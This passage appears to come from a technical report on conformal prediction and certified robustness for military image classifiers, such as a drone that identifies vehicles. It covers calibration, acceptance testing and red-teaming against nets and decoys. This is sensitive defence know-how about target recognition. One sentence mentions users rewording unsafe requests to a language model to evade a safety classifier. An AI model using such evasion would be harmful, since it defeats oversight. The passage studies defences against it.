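The simplest way to handle missing labels is to take larger steps when a label does arrive. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) explains the intermittent version of the adaptive method, which divides each step by the probability of getting a label. If the programme confirms a random 5% of cases, each step is 20 times as large. With γ = 0.01, one confirmed miss takes the drone's level from 0.1 to −0.08. The drone then lists every class until five sets are confirmed correct, which takes about 100 vehicles. A smaller γ avoids such jumps but adapts more slowly.

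The method in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) uses prior knowledge to set the threshold, keeps the long-run guarantee and needs very little memory. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers a system that can track only a limited number of unconfirmed cases. If it can track just one, any label that does not arrive immediately is lost, and the guarantee weakens as immediate labels become rarer.

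*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) covers the case where the device sees the true label only if the prediction set contains it, and otherwise learns only that the set was wrong. This would be the case if a drone's operator picked the right label from its list or pressed "none of these". The method tries different thresholds at random and gradually favours those that have done well. Its guarantee holds even against an enemy who reacts to earlier sets. In tests on ImageNet it approached its coverage target, but its sets were larger than those of a method that saw every label.

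*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no information about any set the device has reported. For each input, the device randomly either reports a set or requests the label. On the drone, this would mean sending a random few per cent of crops to an analyst. The random choice prevents the bias towards easy cases, as long as the analyst can label every crop sent.

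In a test on classifying unsafe requests to a language model, some of which users had reworded to avoid detection, adaptive conformal inference gave smaller prediction sets than the new method at the same coverage. The gap was fairly small considering that adaptive conformal inference received every label and the new method received only about 5% of them. The new method's guarantee assumes that the enemy fixes the whole sequence of inputs in advance. The enemy may know the classifier and the algorithm but cannot react to what the device does.

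The published bounds give very different assurances for 10,000 crops. The table shows how far average error may exceed its target, with 10% as the target for Yang and colleagues:

| Method | Feedback | What the enemy may do | Bound on excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference, γ = 0.01 | Right or wrong for every set | React to earlier sets | 0.9 points |
| Intermittent feedback, step size 0.01 | Right or wrong for a random 5% of sets | Choose the vehicles, but not which ones get confirmed | 1.2 points, averaged over the random confirmations |
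| Yang and colleagues, 20 thresholds | Right or wrong for every set, plus the label if the set contains it | React to earlier sets | At least 23 points |
| Skalse and colleagues, 6 thresholds | The label for a random 4.6% of crops, which get no set | Fix the sequence in advance | 17 points, on average |

The last two bounds are too loose for a contract. The highest coverage that Skalse and colleagues could guarantee over 10,000 crops was 83%, although coverage in their tests was well above the guaranteed level. Yang and colleagues think their bound could be tightened. Among the methods that work with few labels, the intermittent method has the best bound, but a single deployment can do worse than the average.

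### Auditing the old classifier

If the programme can label one batch of new images, it can also learn where the classifier has become unreliable. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, split the new images at random into two parts. They train a small audit model on the first part to predict whether the old classifier's label is right. They use the second part to set a conformal threshold on scores that combine both models. The old classifier stays unchanged, which suits a programme with an approved network.

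For example, the audit model might learn that the label "bus" is often wrong when the image crop shows netting. The drone would then list more classes for such crops and fewer for vehicles in plain view. The audit model can be as simple as a weighted sum of the classifier's outputs, so it need not add noticeable time to a forward pass.

Overall coverage is guaranteed if the labelled images are exchangeable with those the drone will see next, however much both differ from the original training data. A second version groups images by the audit model's prediction and guarantees coverage for each of those groups. For groups based on the classifier's true reliability, the guarantee falls by up to

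(1 + α) × (share of images in the wrong group) / (share of images in the group)

If 5% of images are in the wrong group and the least reliable group makes up 25% of the total, the coverage guarantee for that group drops from 90% to 68%. This audit, like the class-threshold audit by Han and colleagues, needs new labels each time the enemy changes its methods.

### A test from simulation to reality

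A search-and-rescue study published in 2026 compared several of these methods on one classifier. Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, in *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, where SAR means search and rescue, used a network that helps a walking robot recognise terrain. They calibrated on 16,673 patches from simulated images of a disaster arena, then tested on 11,413 patches from photographs of a physical copy. The results for a 90% target were:

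| Method | Coverage | Labels per set, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal with APS | 100% | 5.00 |
| Weighted conformal with APS | 100% | 5.00 |
| APS after temperature scaling | 93.0% | 4.03 |
| Adaptive conformal inference with APS | 90.7% | 3.52 |

The full sets came from the network's scores, not from the move to real images, and split conformal also gave full sets on simulated test images. The network nearly always gives one class almost the entire softmax score, so the running total in APS was within a ten-millionth of 1 for 87% of the calibration patches. The threshold was therefore 1, which no label's total can exceed. Reweighting could not help, because even the most extreme weights in the fitted range would have left the threshold at 1.

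The adaptive method did better partly because it received the true label after every patch, while the other methods used no labels from the real images. Ordinary recalibration on those labels would probably not have helped, since the scores would still have been concentrated at 1. An average set size of 3.52 labels out of 5 is still large, and it could reflect a mix of many full sets and very short ones. The real patches also came from only 72 photographs of one arena, so they provide far less evidence than 11,413 independent examples would.

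Argüello Ron and colleagues also tested temperature scaling on a version of YOLO that labels individual pixels. Its calibration error on real images was only 3.5%, but it had labelled just 1% of the pixels, nearly all of them easy. A temperature fitted in simulation raised that error to 64%, whereas the same procedure cut the terrain network's error from 40% to 7%. Developers who calibrate in simulation should therefore check the result on real images and record how much of the scene the model leaves unlabelled.

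## Conformal prediction that withstands bounded attacks, and its price

Adaptive methods move the threshold after the enemy has changed something, and most need labels from the field. Certified methods make the prediction sets large enough in advance to allow for any change up to a stated size.

The clean crop, meaning the image the camera would have delivered without interference, must be exchangeable with the calibration images. The opponent may know the network, its weights and the clean crop, and may then change the pixel values in any way, as long as the size of the change is at most r. The usual measure of size is

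size = √(sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values)

where black is 0 and white is 1. The aim is at least 90% coverage even if the opponent always picks the worst permitted change. An enemy who chooses where to park, or sets out decoys, changes the clean crop itself, and this threat model covers neither. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) has a weaker aim, which is to cover most of the changes in a random draw. That suits dust or sensor noise better than an enemy looking for the worst case.

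### How noise limits an attack

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to every pixel value before the network runs. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the score for "tank" passes some threshold on a share q of noisy copies of a clean crop. After any change of size r, the share is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so Φ(1.28) is 0.90, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. With q = 90% and σ = 0.5, the share stays above 78% for r = 0.25, above 61% for r = 0.5 and above 23% for r = 1.

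The bound holds for every network. Noisy copies of the clean crop form a cloud around it, and noisy copies of the altered crop form the same cloud shifted by a distance r. If r is small compared with σ, the clouds overlap so much that any network must respond similarly to both. The worst possible network accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Only the position along the direction of the shift then matters, so the formula needs only a one-dimensional bell curve.

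A classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an input keeps its label as long as the winning class has more than half the votes. If "tank" gets 90% of the votes under Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5, the label is guaranteed to stay the same for any change to the input of size up to r = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, where 1.28 is the 90th percentile of the standard normal distribution. This limit r is called the certified radius.

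The network has to recognise vehicles through the noise, and σ = 0.5 is half the range from black to white. Developers therefore usually train the network on images with the same noise or put a denoising network in front of it. A programme with a fixed, approved network could still use the method, but its prediction sets would probably be very large.

### From RSCP to BinCP

In 2022, Gendler and colleagues introduced randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP), which averages each label's score over many noisy copies of the crop, applies Φ⁻¹ to the average and lowers the conformal threshold by r/σ. Any label that passes the original threshold on the clean crop must then pass the lowered one on the altered crop.

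The proof needs the exact average, which would take infinitely many passes. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, pointed out that RSCP used an estimate without allowing for its error, so the guarantee did not hold in practice. Correcting this is difficult because the threshold depends on every calibration image. If each of 10,000 images has an error bound that holds with 99.9% confidence, the chance that all the bounds hold is less than 0.005%.

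Their corrected version, RSCP+, treats the estimated average as the score, so it needs an error allowance only for the new crop. With 256 passes the allowance is about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and RSCP+ has to apply it twice. With the original scores, RSCP+ listed all 10 classes for every CIFAR-10 image and all 1,000 for every ImageNet image. Yan and colleagues then stretched the score scale around the threshold, so that lowering the threshold let in fewer labels. This cut the CIFAR-10 sets to 2.3 labels at r = 0.125, and using 4,096 passes cut them to 1.8. The stretching used 500 extra held-out images, which would be half of what the drone's developers have.

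CAS, the method in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, uses the whole distribution of the noisy scores instead of only their average. An average of 0.5 could come from scores that are all near 0.5, or from a mixture of zeros and ones. A bound based only on the average must allow for the mixture, so with r/σ = 0.5 it lets the average rise to 0.69. But if all the noisy scores lie between 0.45 and 0.55, no attack can push the average above 0.55. The tighter bound gives smaller sets, but estimating a whole distribution takes many passes.

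Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) found that CAS's sets grew considerably with fewer than 2,000 passes. On ImageNet, even 2,000 passes gave full sets at a 90% target. Their own method, BinCP, only counts how many noisy copies give a label a score above a cut-off. In their tests, calibration set the cut-off so that a label had to exceed it on 60% of the copies to be included. With r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the Gaussian bound lowers this requirement to 40% to allow for an attack. About 150 passes were enough for small sets on CIFAR-10, because the same adjustment applies to every image and estimating a share takes fewer passes than estimating a distribution.

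On the example drone, 150 passes run one after another would take 1.8 seconds and use 27 J per crop, and 2,000 would take 24 seconds and use 360 J. Both times are far longer than the 33 ms frame.

### RCP1: one noisy pass

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, avoid the sampling by bounding the coverage itself instead of the score of each image. Their method, RCP1, has three steps:

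1. Add fresh noise once to each calibration image, and record the score of its true label.
2. Set the conformal threshold from these scores, but for a coverage 1 − α′ that is higher than the target.
3. At run time, add fresh noise to the crop, run the network once and list every label that reaches the threshold.

The value of α′ follows from the Gaussian bound. Adding the same kind of noise to every image keeps the images exchangeable, so without an attack the coverage, averaged over crops, is at least 1 − α′. For a given crop, let β be the chance, over the noise alone, that the set contains the true label. An attack of size r cannot lower this chance below Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ).

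The remaining step is to average over crops. The bound is a convex function of β, so the average of the bounds is never lower than the bound at the average β. Suppose half the crops have β = 1 and half have β = 0.8, which averages 90%. With r/σ = 0.5, the bounds are 100% and 63%, which average 82%, while the bound for a β of 90% is 78%. Coverage under attack is therefore at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α′) − r/σ). Setting this equal to the target 1 − α gives the rule:

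1 − α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ)

For the drone, with a 90% target and σ = 0.5, the rule gives:

| Radius r | Coverage to calibrate for | Threshold among 1,000 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 100th smallest |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 37th |
| 0.5 | 98.9% | 11th |
| 0.75 | 99.7% | 2nd |
| 1 | 99.95% | None, so every set is full |

Certifying a radius of 1 would require about 1,940 calibration images. With 1,000 images, the drone can certify a radius of at most about 0.9 at this noise level. Doubling σ would double that radius, but the extra noise would hide more of the vehicle.

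RCP1 needs only a single pass, but its guarantee is weaker. With RSCP, CAS and BinCP, the prediction set for an altered crop contains the true label whenever the set for the clean crop does, apart from a small allowance for sampling error. RCP1 guarantees only that the sets for altered crops contain the true label often enough on average, over the random noise as well as the crops. An opponent who knew the noise in advance could choose an alteration that works against that particular draw. The drone therefore needs a random number generator that the enemy cannot predict, and it must draw new noise for every crop.

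This conflicts with the earlier advice to fix the random dropout masks so that a tester gets the same set twice, because fixed noise would void RCP1's guarantee. The developers could instead log the noise seed after each answer, which lets a tester reproduce the result without revealing the noise to the enemy beforehand. An operator would still see the set for the same crop change from frame to frame, and Zargarbashi and colleagues found that set sizes varied considerably more with RCP1 than with BinCP.

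### Set sizes, accuracy and run times

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested RCP1 with a 90% target on networks trained with noise. The average numbers of labels per set on clean images were:

| Radius r | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | ImageNet | ImageNet sets with at most 5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 14 | 43% |
| 0.25 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 34 | 29% |
| 0.50 | 10 | 5.3 | 98 | 16% |
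| 0.75 | 10 | 10 | 275 | 6% |

Stronger noise makes the sets larger at small radii and smaller at large ones. The full sets on CIFAR-10 are probably due as much to too few calibration images as to a weak network. The test used about 200 calibration images, but r = 0.75 with σ = 0.5 needs about 370. The drone's 1,000 images would give a usable threshold at that radius, but that threshold would be the second-lowest score, which is likely to be so low that most sets would still list nearly every class.

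BinCP needed about 150 passes to match RCP1's set size at r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5. At r = 0.75, BinCP's sets were about four labels smaller than RCP1's full sets. More passes are therefore worthwhile where time allows, such as on a ground station.

Noise also lowers accuracy. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) report in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that a smoothed ResNet-50 correctly classified and certified 60% of ImageNet images at r = 0, 54% at r = 0.25 and 48% at r = 0.5. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% correctly. This comparison slightly overstates the loss because it counts images as failures when the vote was too close to certify, but a loss of more than ten percentage points seems likely.

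Larger networks handle noise better. One test of RCP1 used a denoising network with 552 million weights followed by a classifier with 305 million. On an H100, a data-centre processor, 1,000 ImageNet images took 33 seconds with one pass each and 71 minutes with 128 passes. A single pass took 33 ms per image on a processor that no small drone could carry, so the example drone would need a much smaller network trained on noisy images. One pass through that network would still take about 12 ms, plus the time to generate 150,528 random numbers.

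The guarantee is conservative. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski attacked CIFAR-10 images and found that the coverage of ordinary conformal sets fell to nearly zero at very small radii. With smoothing, coverage fell much more slowly, even without correcting the threshold. Some of the benefit therefore comes from running the network on noisy images.

The same single noisy pass works with conformal risk control. In street scenes, RCP1 marked the areas that might contain cars and was allowed to miss 15% of the car pixels on average. Accounting for attacks with r = 0.06 increased the marked area from 8.3% to 11.0% of the image for cars, and from 18.9% to 25.2% for pedestrians.

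### Verifiers and Lipschitz-bounded networks

Two other approaches need no noise at run time. One uses a network verifier, which calculates how far each score could move under any permitted change to the input. For example, if one unit can vary between 1.9 and 2.1 and another between 0.9 and 1.1, then three times the first minus the second lies between 4.6 and 5.4. The verifier calculates such ranges for every layer. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the resulting score ranges to enlarge the prediction sets.

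The ranges tend to widen with every layer, so verifiers work best on small networks and tiny changes. Verifiers also need the network's weights, which a supplier may refuse to release. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, who developed BinCP, note that the published verifier results used r = 0.02 and that BinCP's sets were half as large at the same radius. An independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

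A Lipschitz-bounded network restricts how much each layer can stretch its input, so that no score can change by more than L times the size of the change to the image. Lowering the conformal threshold by L × r is then enough to withstand attacks of size up to r. Massena and colleagues applied this to conformal prediction in 2025. The method takes one ordinary pass and gives the same answer every time, which makes testing easier, and it uses no random numbers that an enemy could predict. However, developers have to train a special network from the start, and that network is less accurate. In RCP1's tests on CIFAR-10 with a large network, RCP1 produced smaller sets than both noise-free methods at the small radii where all of them could be compared.

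The Lipschitz approach may still be the better choice for a programme that trains its own network and must reproduce every answer exactly. RCP1 suits a programme that can train with noise but wants to keep a standard network design.

### Proxy certificates

A full smoothing certificate shows whether the label for one image could change under attack. In the tests for Zargarbashi and colleagues' 2026 paper, this certificate took 2,000 passes per image, 50 to choose the label by majority vote and 1,950 to certify it. Their method replaces the certification passes with a proxy that approves the label if its score on a single noisy copy of the image exceeds a cut-off.

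To set the cut-off, developers run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images. They then apply conformal risk control so that, on average, the attack changes the label and the proxy still approves it for at most 5% of all images. To allow for the attack, they must calibrate to a stricter limit, which is 1.6% at r = 0.25 and 0.4% at r = 0.5 when σ is 0.5. Calibrating to these limits requires at least 62 and 244 images, respectively. The images need no labels, which helps if conditions change and the programme has to recalibrate.

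The cost depends on whether it includes choosing the label. These figures are for ImageNet at r = 0.14, and the drone times assume 12 ms per pass:

| Method | Passes for the certificate | Passes including the label | Total time on the drone | Certified and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing certificate | 1,950 | 2,000 | 24 s | 56% |
| Proxy alone | 1 | 51 | 0.6 s | 49% |
| Proxy, then full certificate if it rejects | 779 on average | 829 on average | 10 s | Not given |
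| Lipschitz-bounded network (LiResNet) | 1 | 1 | 12 ms | 35% |

The proxy cuts the computation for certification by a factor of 1,950, but for the whole answer by a factor of only 39. The whole answer still takes 0.6 seconds per crop, far longer than the drone's deadline allows. The newest Lipschitz-bounded network in the paper's comparison reaches 41%, but has about 2 billion weights, more than twenty times as many as ViT-Base.

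A third version, ProxC-A, takes both the label and the approval from the same noisy pass, so it needs 12 ms in total. It approved 29% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at r = 0.25 and none at r = 0.75. With similar approval rates, the drone would have to send most crops to an analyst or leave them unlabelled.

The proxy's 5% limit is an average over all images, including those it does not approve, so the error rate among approved images can be higher. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.12, about 6% of approvals were false, and for cats and deer 12% were. The full certificate has no such errors beyond a small sampling allowance, but it certifies only that a label will not change, not that the label is correct. At r = 0.14 it approved 70% of the ImageNet images, but only 56% were both certified and correct, so one certified label in five was wrong before any attack. Prediction sets address this problem directly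 because their guarantee concerns the true label.

### How small the certified changes are

All these guarantees stop at radii that are tiny compared with anything an enemy does to a vehicle. The drone's crop has 150,528 pixel values, and a camera normally records each as one of 256 grey levels. The sizes of some simple changes are:

| Change to the crop | Size |
|---|---|
| Every value by 0.16 of a grey level | 0.25 |
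| Every value by one grey level | 1.5 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1.7 |
| Every value by 1% of the full range | 3.9 |
| A 10 by 10 patch from black to white | 17 |
| A 50 by 50 patch from black to white | 87 |

A radius of 0.25 is too small to cover a change of one grey level across the image, and a thin cloud passing in front of the sun would exceed it many times over. Calibration images taken in varied light can account for natural changes like this. A camouflage net or a new coat of paint also changes the image by much more than any certified radius, but the calibration set may contain nothing like it.

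Adding more noise cannot extend the guarantee to the patch. To certify a change of size 87 at the same 98.9% calibration level that r = 0.5 needs, σ would have to be 87 times the range from black to white, which would leave no trace of the vehicle. Shrinking the crop to 32 by 32 pixels would reduce the patch's size to about 12, which is still far too large, and would discard most of the detail. Because the effect of a radius depends on image size, radii for CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 images are not comparable with the drone's. A radius of 0.25 spread evenly allows a change of 1.15 grey levels per value on CIFAR-10, seven times as much as on the drone's crops.

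The certificates fit best where an opponent can alter the digital image but must avoid notice, for instance when tampering with a video feed that an analyst also watches. On a drone with no link to an operator, someone who broke into the camera software would have no reason to keep the changes small. A buyer can learn almost nothing about resistance to camouflage from a certified radius in a supplier's brochure, and should ask for the size of the physical changes it is meant to cover, in the same units as the radius.

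*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) describes a method without radii for software that detects attacks on computer networks. The software computes the score from a representation of the traffic that a defined group of attacks leaves unchanged, so the guarantee is exact for those attacks, however large they are. To use this method, a drone would need a measurement that the enemy cannot alter. Paint might not change a vehicle's measured length, but a net can hide it and an inflatable decoy can copy it.

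## Choosing and acceptance-testing a method for three kinds of platform

No certified method covers changes as large as a camouflage net or a decoy. A programme therefore has to choose a method that suits its device and its users, and then measure how the finished system copes with altered vehicles. Five questions settle most of the choice:

1. What will the system do with a large prediction set? An analyst can use "fuel truck or bus", but a drone without a radio link may only be able to break off. The drone's requirement should then limit the error rate among single-label answers.
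2. Can the programme retrain the network? If not, it can still use temperature scaling, last-layer Laplace, feature-density scores and conformal thresholds.
3. How many passes fit on a hot module, with the largest number of crops the requirement allows? Fewer than five rules out a standard ensemble, unless the mission can wait longer for each answer.
4. Will anyone label a random sample of images after fielding? The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) notes that many forward units will lack the high-bandwidth links needed to retrain and retest models remotely. Without labels, nobody can tell when a threshold has gone out of date, so it needs an expiry date.
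5. Which enemy changes are likely? Separate class thresholds handle a new mix of vehicles. For nets the programme already knows, it can add photographs of netted vehicles to the calibration set. Decoys call for an alarm for unfamiliar objects, and smoothing helps only against slight tampering with the digital image.

The table gives passes per crop and memory beyond that of a plain network. Figures that depend on the number of features or classes use the drone's 512 features and 8 classes. "None" means the method gives no usable bound without a test on fresh images.

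| Method | Passes | Extra memory | Retraining | Guarantee | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | One number | No | None | Held-out images resemble those in use | Confident errors on unfamiliar objects |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1 | 1–8.4 MB | No | None | The features show what is unfamiliar | A harvester with a tank's features |
| Feature-density alarm | 1 | 8.4 MB | No | False alarm rate, with a conformal threshold | Exchangeable familiar images | A decoy with a tank's features |
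| Evidential network | 1 | Almost none | Yes | None | The penalty weight suits the task | Uncertainty that reflects the penalty |
| Monte Carlo dropout | About 30 | Almost none | Only if the network lacks dropout | None | Masked networks differ enough | Too little doubt about new objects |
| Variational Bayesian network | About 30 | One more set of weights | Yes | None | Prior and approximation are sound | Samples that share the same mistakes |
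| Deep ensemble | 5 | Four more sets of weights | Yes | None | Members make different mistakes | All members learn one shortcut |
| Conformal, one threshold | Same as the network | One number | No | Average coverage | Exchangeability | Low coverage for one class or condition |
| Conformal, class thresholds | Same as the network | One number per class | No | Coverage in each class | Exchangeability within each class | Full sets when a class has few images |
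| Adaptive conformal | Same as the network | Stored calibration scores | No | Long-run error rate | A label after every set | Late or selective labels |
| Single-pass smoothing (RCP1) | 1 | Almost none | Yes, with noise | Average coverage under small pixel changes | The change stays within the radius | Any physical disguise |

### A ground sensor with 256 KB of storage

The first invented platform is a battery-powered sensor beside a track. Its chip has 256 KB of flash and takes 0.3 seconds per pass, like the smaller board in Ghanathe and Wilton's tests. The sensor wakes about 50 times a day and has half a second to classify a small image as a person, an animal, a wheeled vehicle or a tracked vehicle. The programme trains its own network and has 150 calibration images per class, but nobody will label images after fielding. The programme expects the mix of traffic to change and the lens to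 get dirty.

A plain network with a separate conformal threshold for each class suits this sensor best. The method adds only four stored numbers and maintains coverage when the mix of traffic changes, though a dirty lens can still lower it. With 150 images, each threshold's coverage has a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points.

When a prediction set contains more than one label, the sensor sends a thumbnail by radio. If that happens one time in five, it sends ten images a day, and the battery needs enough capacity for this. *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (2025) pairs a small local model with a larger remote one and measures how often the local model passes a case on, as well as coverage and set size.

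QUTE, the single-pass ensemble for microcontrollers, is the runner-up. It also fits on the chip and adds about 7 ms. Its measured advantage is lower calibration error, but a conformal threshold doesn't need calibrated scores. QUTE would become the better choice if it gave clearly smaller prediction sets at the same coverage on night images and dirty-lens images. A chip with 2 MB of flash would also change the comparison, because a full ensemble of two models would fit.

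### The drone

The drone can run one pass on each of two crops per frame. We assume that its developers train the network themselves, that jamming prevents any labelling during the mission, and that the enemy uses both nets and decoys.

The best fit is again a plain network with class thresholds, but with a feature-density alarm added. The developers can use 200 of the 1,000 calibration images to set the alarm at a 5% false alarm rate. They then discard any of the other 800 images that trigger the alarm and set the class thresholds on the rest, about 95 per class. At a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage is 3 percentage points in each class. The drone names a vehicle only if the prediction set has one label and the alarm has not triggered. Otherwise it keeps watching or breaks off.

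An ensemble of five networks is the second choice. It needs 60 ms per crop, so it fits only if the drone classifies every third frame and has one vehicle in view. In the benchmarks, ensembles separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones somewhat better than single networks did, which matters against decoys. The developers should switch to the ensemble if ten classifications a second are enough, vehicles rarely appear together, and it catches clearly more harvesters and decoys at the same false alarm rate.

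### A satellite with five seconds per image

The last hypothetical platform carries the same module as the drone and a network of the same size, but it has five seconds to process each image. It finds up to 50 ships per image and sorts them into eight types. Analysts on the ground label about 500 randomly chosen crops a month.

The satellite has time to run an ensemble of five models, which takes three seconds and 45 J for 50 ships. The programme can set a conformal threshold on the averaged scores and recalculate it each month using the new labels. Large prediction sets are useful here because they show which crops should get priority on the limited downlink. The satellite must also send the random sample, regardless of set size, because otherwise the labels will come mainly from difficult ships.

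The runner-up is a single network with the same monthly threshold. Its main advantage is that it is quicker to replace. If the uplink carries 100 kilobits per second for an hour a day, a new 172 MB network takes about four days to upload and a new ensemble takes about 19. A new threshold takes less than a second. The single network would be better if the programme expects to retrain every few weeks, or if the ensemble's sets are hardly smaller than the single network's.

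### Running the acceptance test

The test should use the final compiled system. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that simulating a system with anything other than its actual software, operating system and processors risks missing important failure modes. A suitable order is:

1. Record the exact versions of the weights, compiler, camera software and thresholds, and freeze them.
2. Collect test images that the developers have never seen, with one image per vehicle.
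3. Run them on the target module at its working temperature, and save every score as well as every set.
4. Count the misses, the set sizes, the empty and full sets, and the wrong single-label answers.
5. Run the red-team images and report them separately.

Published defence guidance supports most of these steps but leaves the sample sizes open. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), in advice to US defence evaluators, says that a test set must be large enough to keep random variation small, and recommends reporting results separately for subsets. It also advises against reusing a test set that developers have already received for their own evaluation. The Department of Defense manual calls for the independent test set to grow over time and to cover the conditions of use "with statistical significance", but does not specify a number of images. In 2023 the National Academies found that the US Air Force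 had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI in its major programmes. A drone programme should also consult the Department of Defense's newer *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

### How many images the test needs

The earlier calculation for 300 error-free labels also gives the minimum test sizes. With no misses, 29 independent images are enough to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 10% (0.9²⁹ = 4.7%), and 299 are enough to show that it is at most 1%. ASTM publishes a standard for tests with no failures.

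When there are k misses in n images, the exact upper bound is the miss rate p that solves

P(at most k misses in n images) = 0.05

where the probability comes from the binomial distribution. Allowing some misses takes more images but gives a good system a better chance of passing:

| Misses allowed | Images to show at most 10% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 5% | Images to show at most 1% |
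|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 299 |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 628 |
| 5 | 103 | 59% | 1,049 |
| 10 | 167 | 78% | 1,693 |

A drone with a true coverage of exactly 90% would fail any of these tests for the 10% limit at least 95% of the time. If the contract requires proof of 90% coverage, the developers should therefore calibrate for about 95% and accept larger sets. Aiming only slightly above 90% means testing on many more images. A drone with a true coverage of 91.5% would need roughly 2,400 images to have an 80% chance of passing.

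Exact bounds are safer than the usual normal approximation. Lu (2020) warns in *Estimating Instrument Performance* that the simplest version of the approximation may be unsuitable even for fairly large samples. In one of Lu's examples, an instrument succeeds in 17 of 20 trials, and the approximation with a standard correction gives an upper limit of 100.5% for the success rate. Even exact intervals are wide with only 20 trials. In a handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, four defects in 20 trials give an exact 90% interval of 7% to 40% for the defect rate.

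### Results by class and condition

Suppose the drone's test has 480 ordinary images, 60 of each class, and gives these invented results:

| Condition | Images | Misses | Coverage | Lower bound on coverage, 95% confidence | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 300 | 11 | 96.3% | 94.0% | 1.3 |
| Dusk | 100 | 9 | 91.0% | 84.8% | 1.7 |
| Dust | 80 | 16 | 80.0% | 71% | 2.4 |
| All | 480 | 36 | 92.5% | 90.2% | 1.6 |

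The drone meets a 90% coverage requirement overall but clearly falls short in dust. At dusk its measured coverage is above 90%, but 100 images are too few to prove that it meets the requirement. The overall figure depends on the mix of conditions in the test, so it applies only to missions with a similar mix.

Results for individual classes need the same care. If the sets omit the right label for 6 of the 60 fuel trucks, measured coverage is 90%, but the lower confidence bound is 81%. If the bound for each of eight classes holds with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 34%. Showing 90% coverage in all eight classes with 95% joint confidence takes 49 images per class, or 392 in total, with no misses.

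Average set size can also mislead. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), one method listed all 1,000 ImageNet classes in 6% of trials, and the reported average excluded those trials. A test report should therefore include sets that contain every class in the average, and also report their share.

### The red-team set

The red team should build its images after the developers freeze the thresholds. Otherwise the developers can adjust the system to the particular nets and decoys in the test. The team should have a copy of the network, because an enemy may capture a drone. It also needs people who understand both software and physical disguise. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a system can pass separate reviews even though the cyber team overlooks altered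 inputs and the safety board checks only the mechanics.

If the team tries 50 ways of draping a net and reports only the photograph on which the classifier did worst, it shows that a weakness exists but not how often that arrangement works. The team should choose its best arrangement on one group of vehicles, then test it on others and count how many the classifier misses.

Suppose the prediction sets include the right label for 27 of 60 netted vehicles. Coverage is then 45%, with a lower bound of 34%. Another 60 images show harvesters and decoys, which have no correct label, so the tester instead reports the share of these images that the alarm flags. If it flags 41, the share is 68%, with a lower bound of 57%. These bounds apply only to the nets and objects the team used.

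### When to recalibrate

A threshold applies only to the exact system that produced its calibration scores. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested the effect of changing the numerical precision or the softmax temperature after calibration. On one set of multiple-choice questions, average coverage across eight models was 90.2% with matching settings and 63.9% with mismatched ones. Nine of the eleven mismatched settings had a different temperature, so changing precision alone probably lowers coverage less. In some other cases coverage rose, so it is not safe to guess the direction of the error.

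Image networks also differ in how much they degrade at lower precision. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026), converting ResNet-50 to 8 bits cut its accuracy from 73.0% to 66.5%. Wide ResNet-50 lost only 1 to 2 points of accuracy, but a measure of how well its scores separated the classes fell by 8%, so an accuracy check would have missed most of that change.

Recalibration restores the guarantee. *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (2026) proves that coverage holds when the calibration scores come from the same quantized software as the scores in use. Compression then costs only larger sets. For the drone, the changes that should trigger recalibration are:

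| Change | What recalibration needs |
|---|---|
| New weights | The stored calibration images, if none of them entered the new training set |
| New compiler or runtime software | The stored calibration images |
| New precision, temperature or number of passes | The stored calibration images |
| New detector or crop margin | New crops from stored, labelled frames |
| New camera, lens or image processing | Newly labelled images from that camera |
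| New theatre or season | Newly labelled images from the new conditions |

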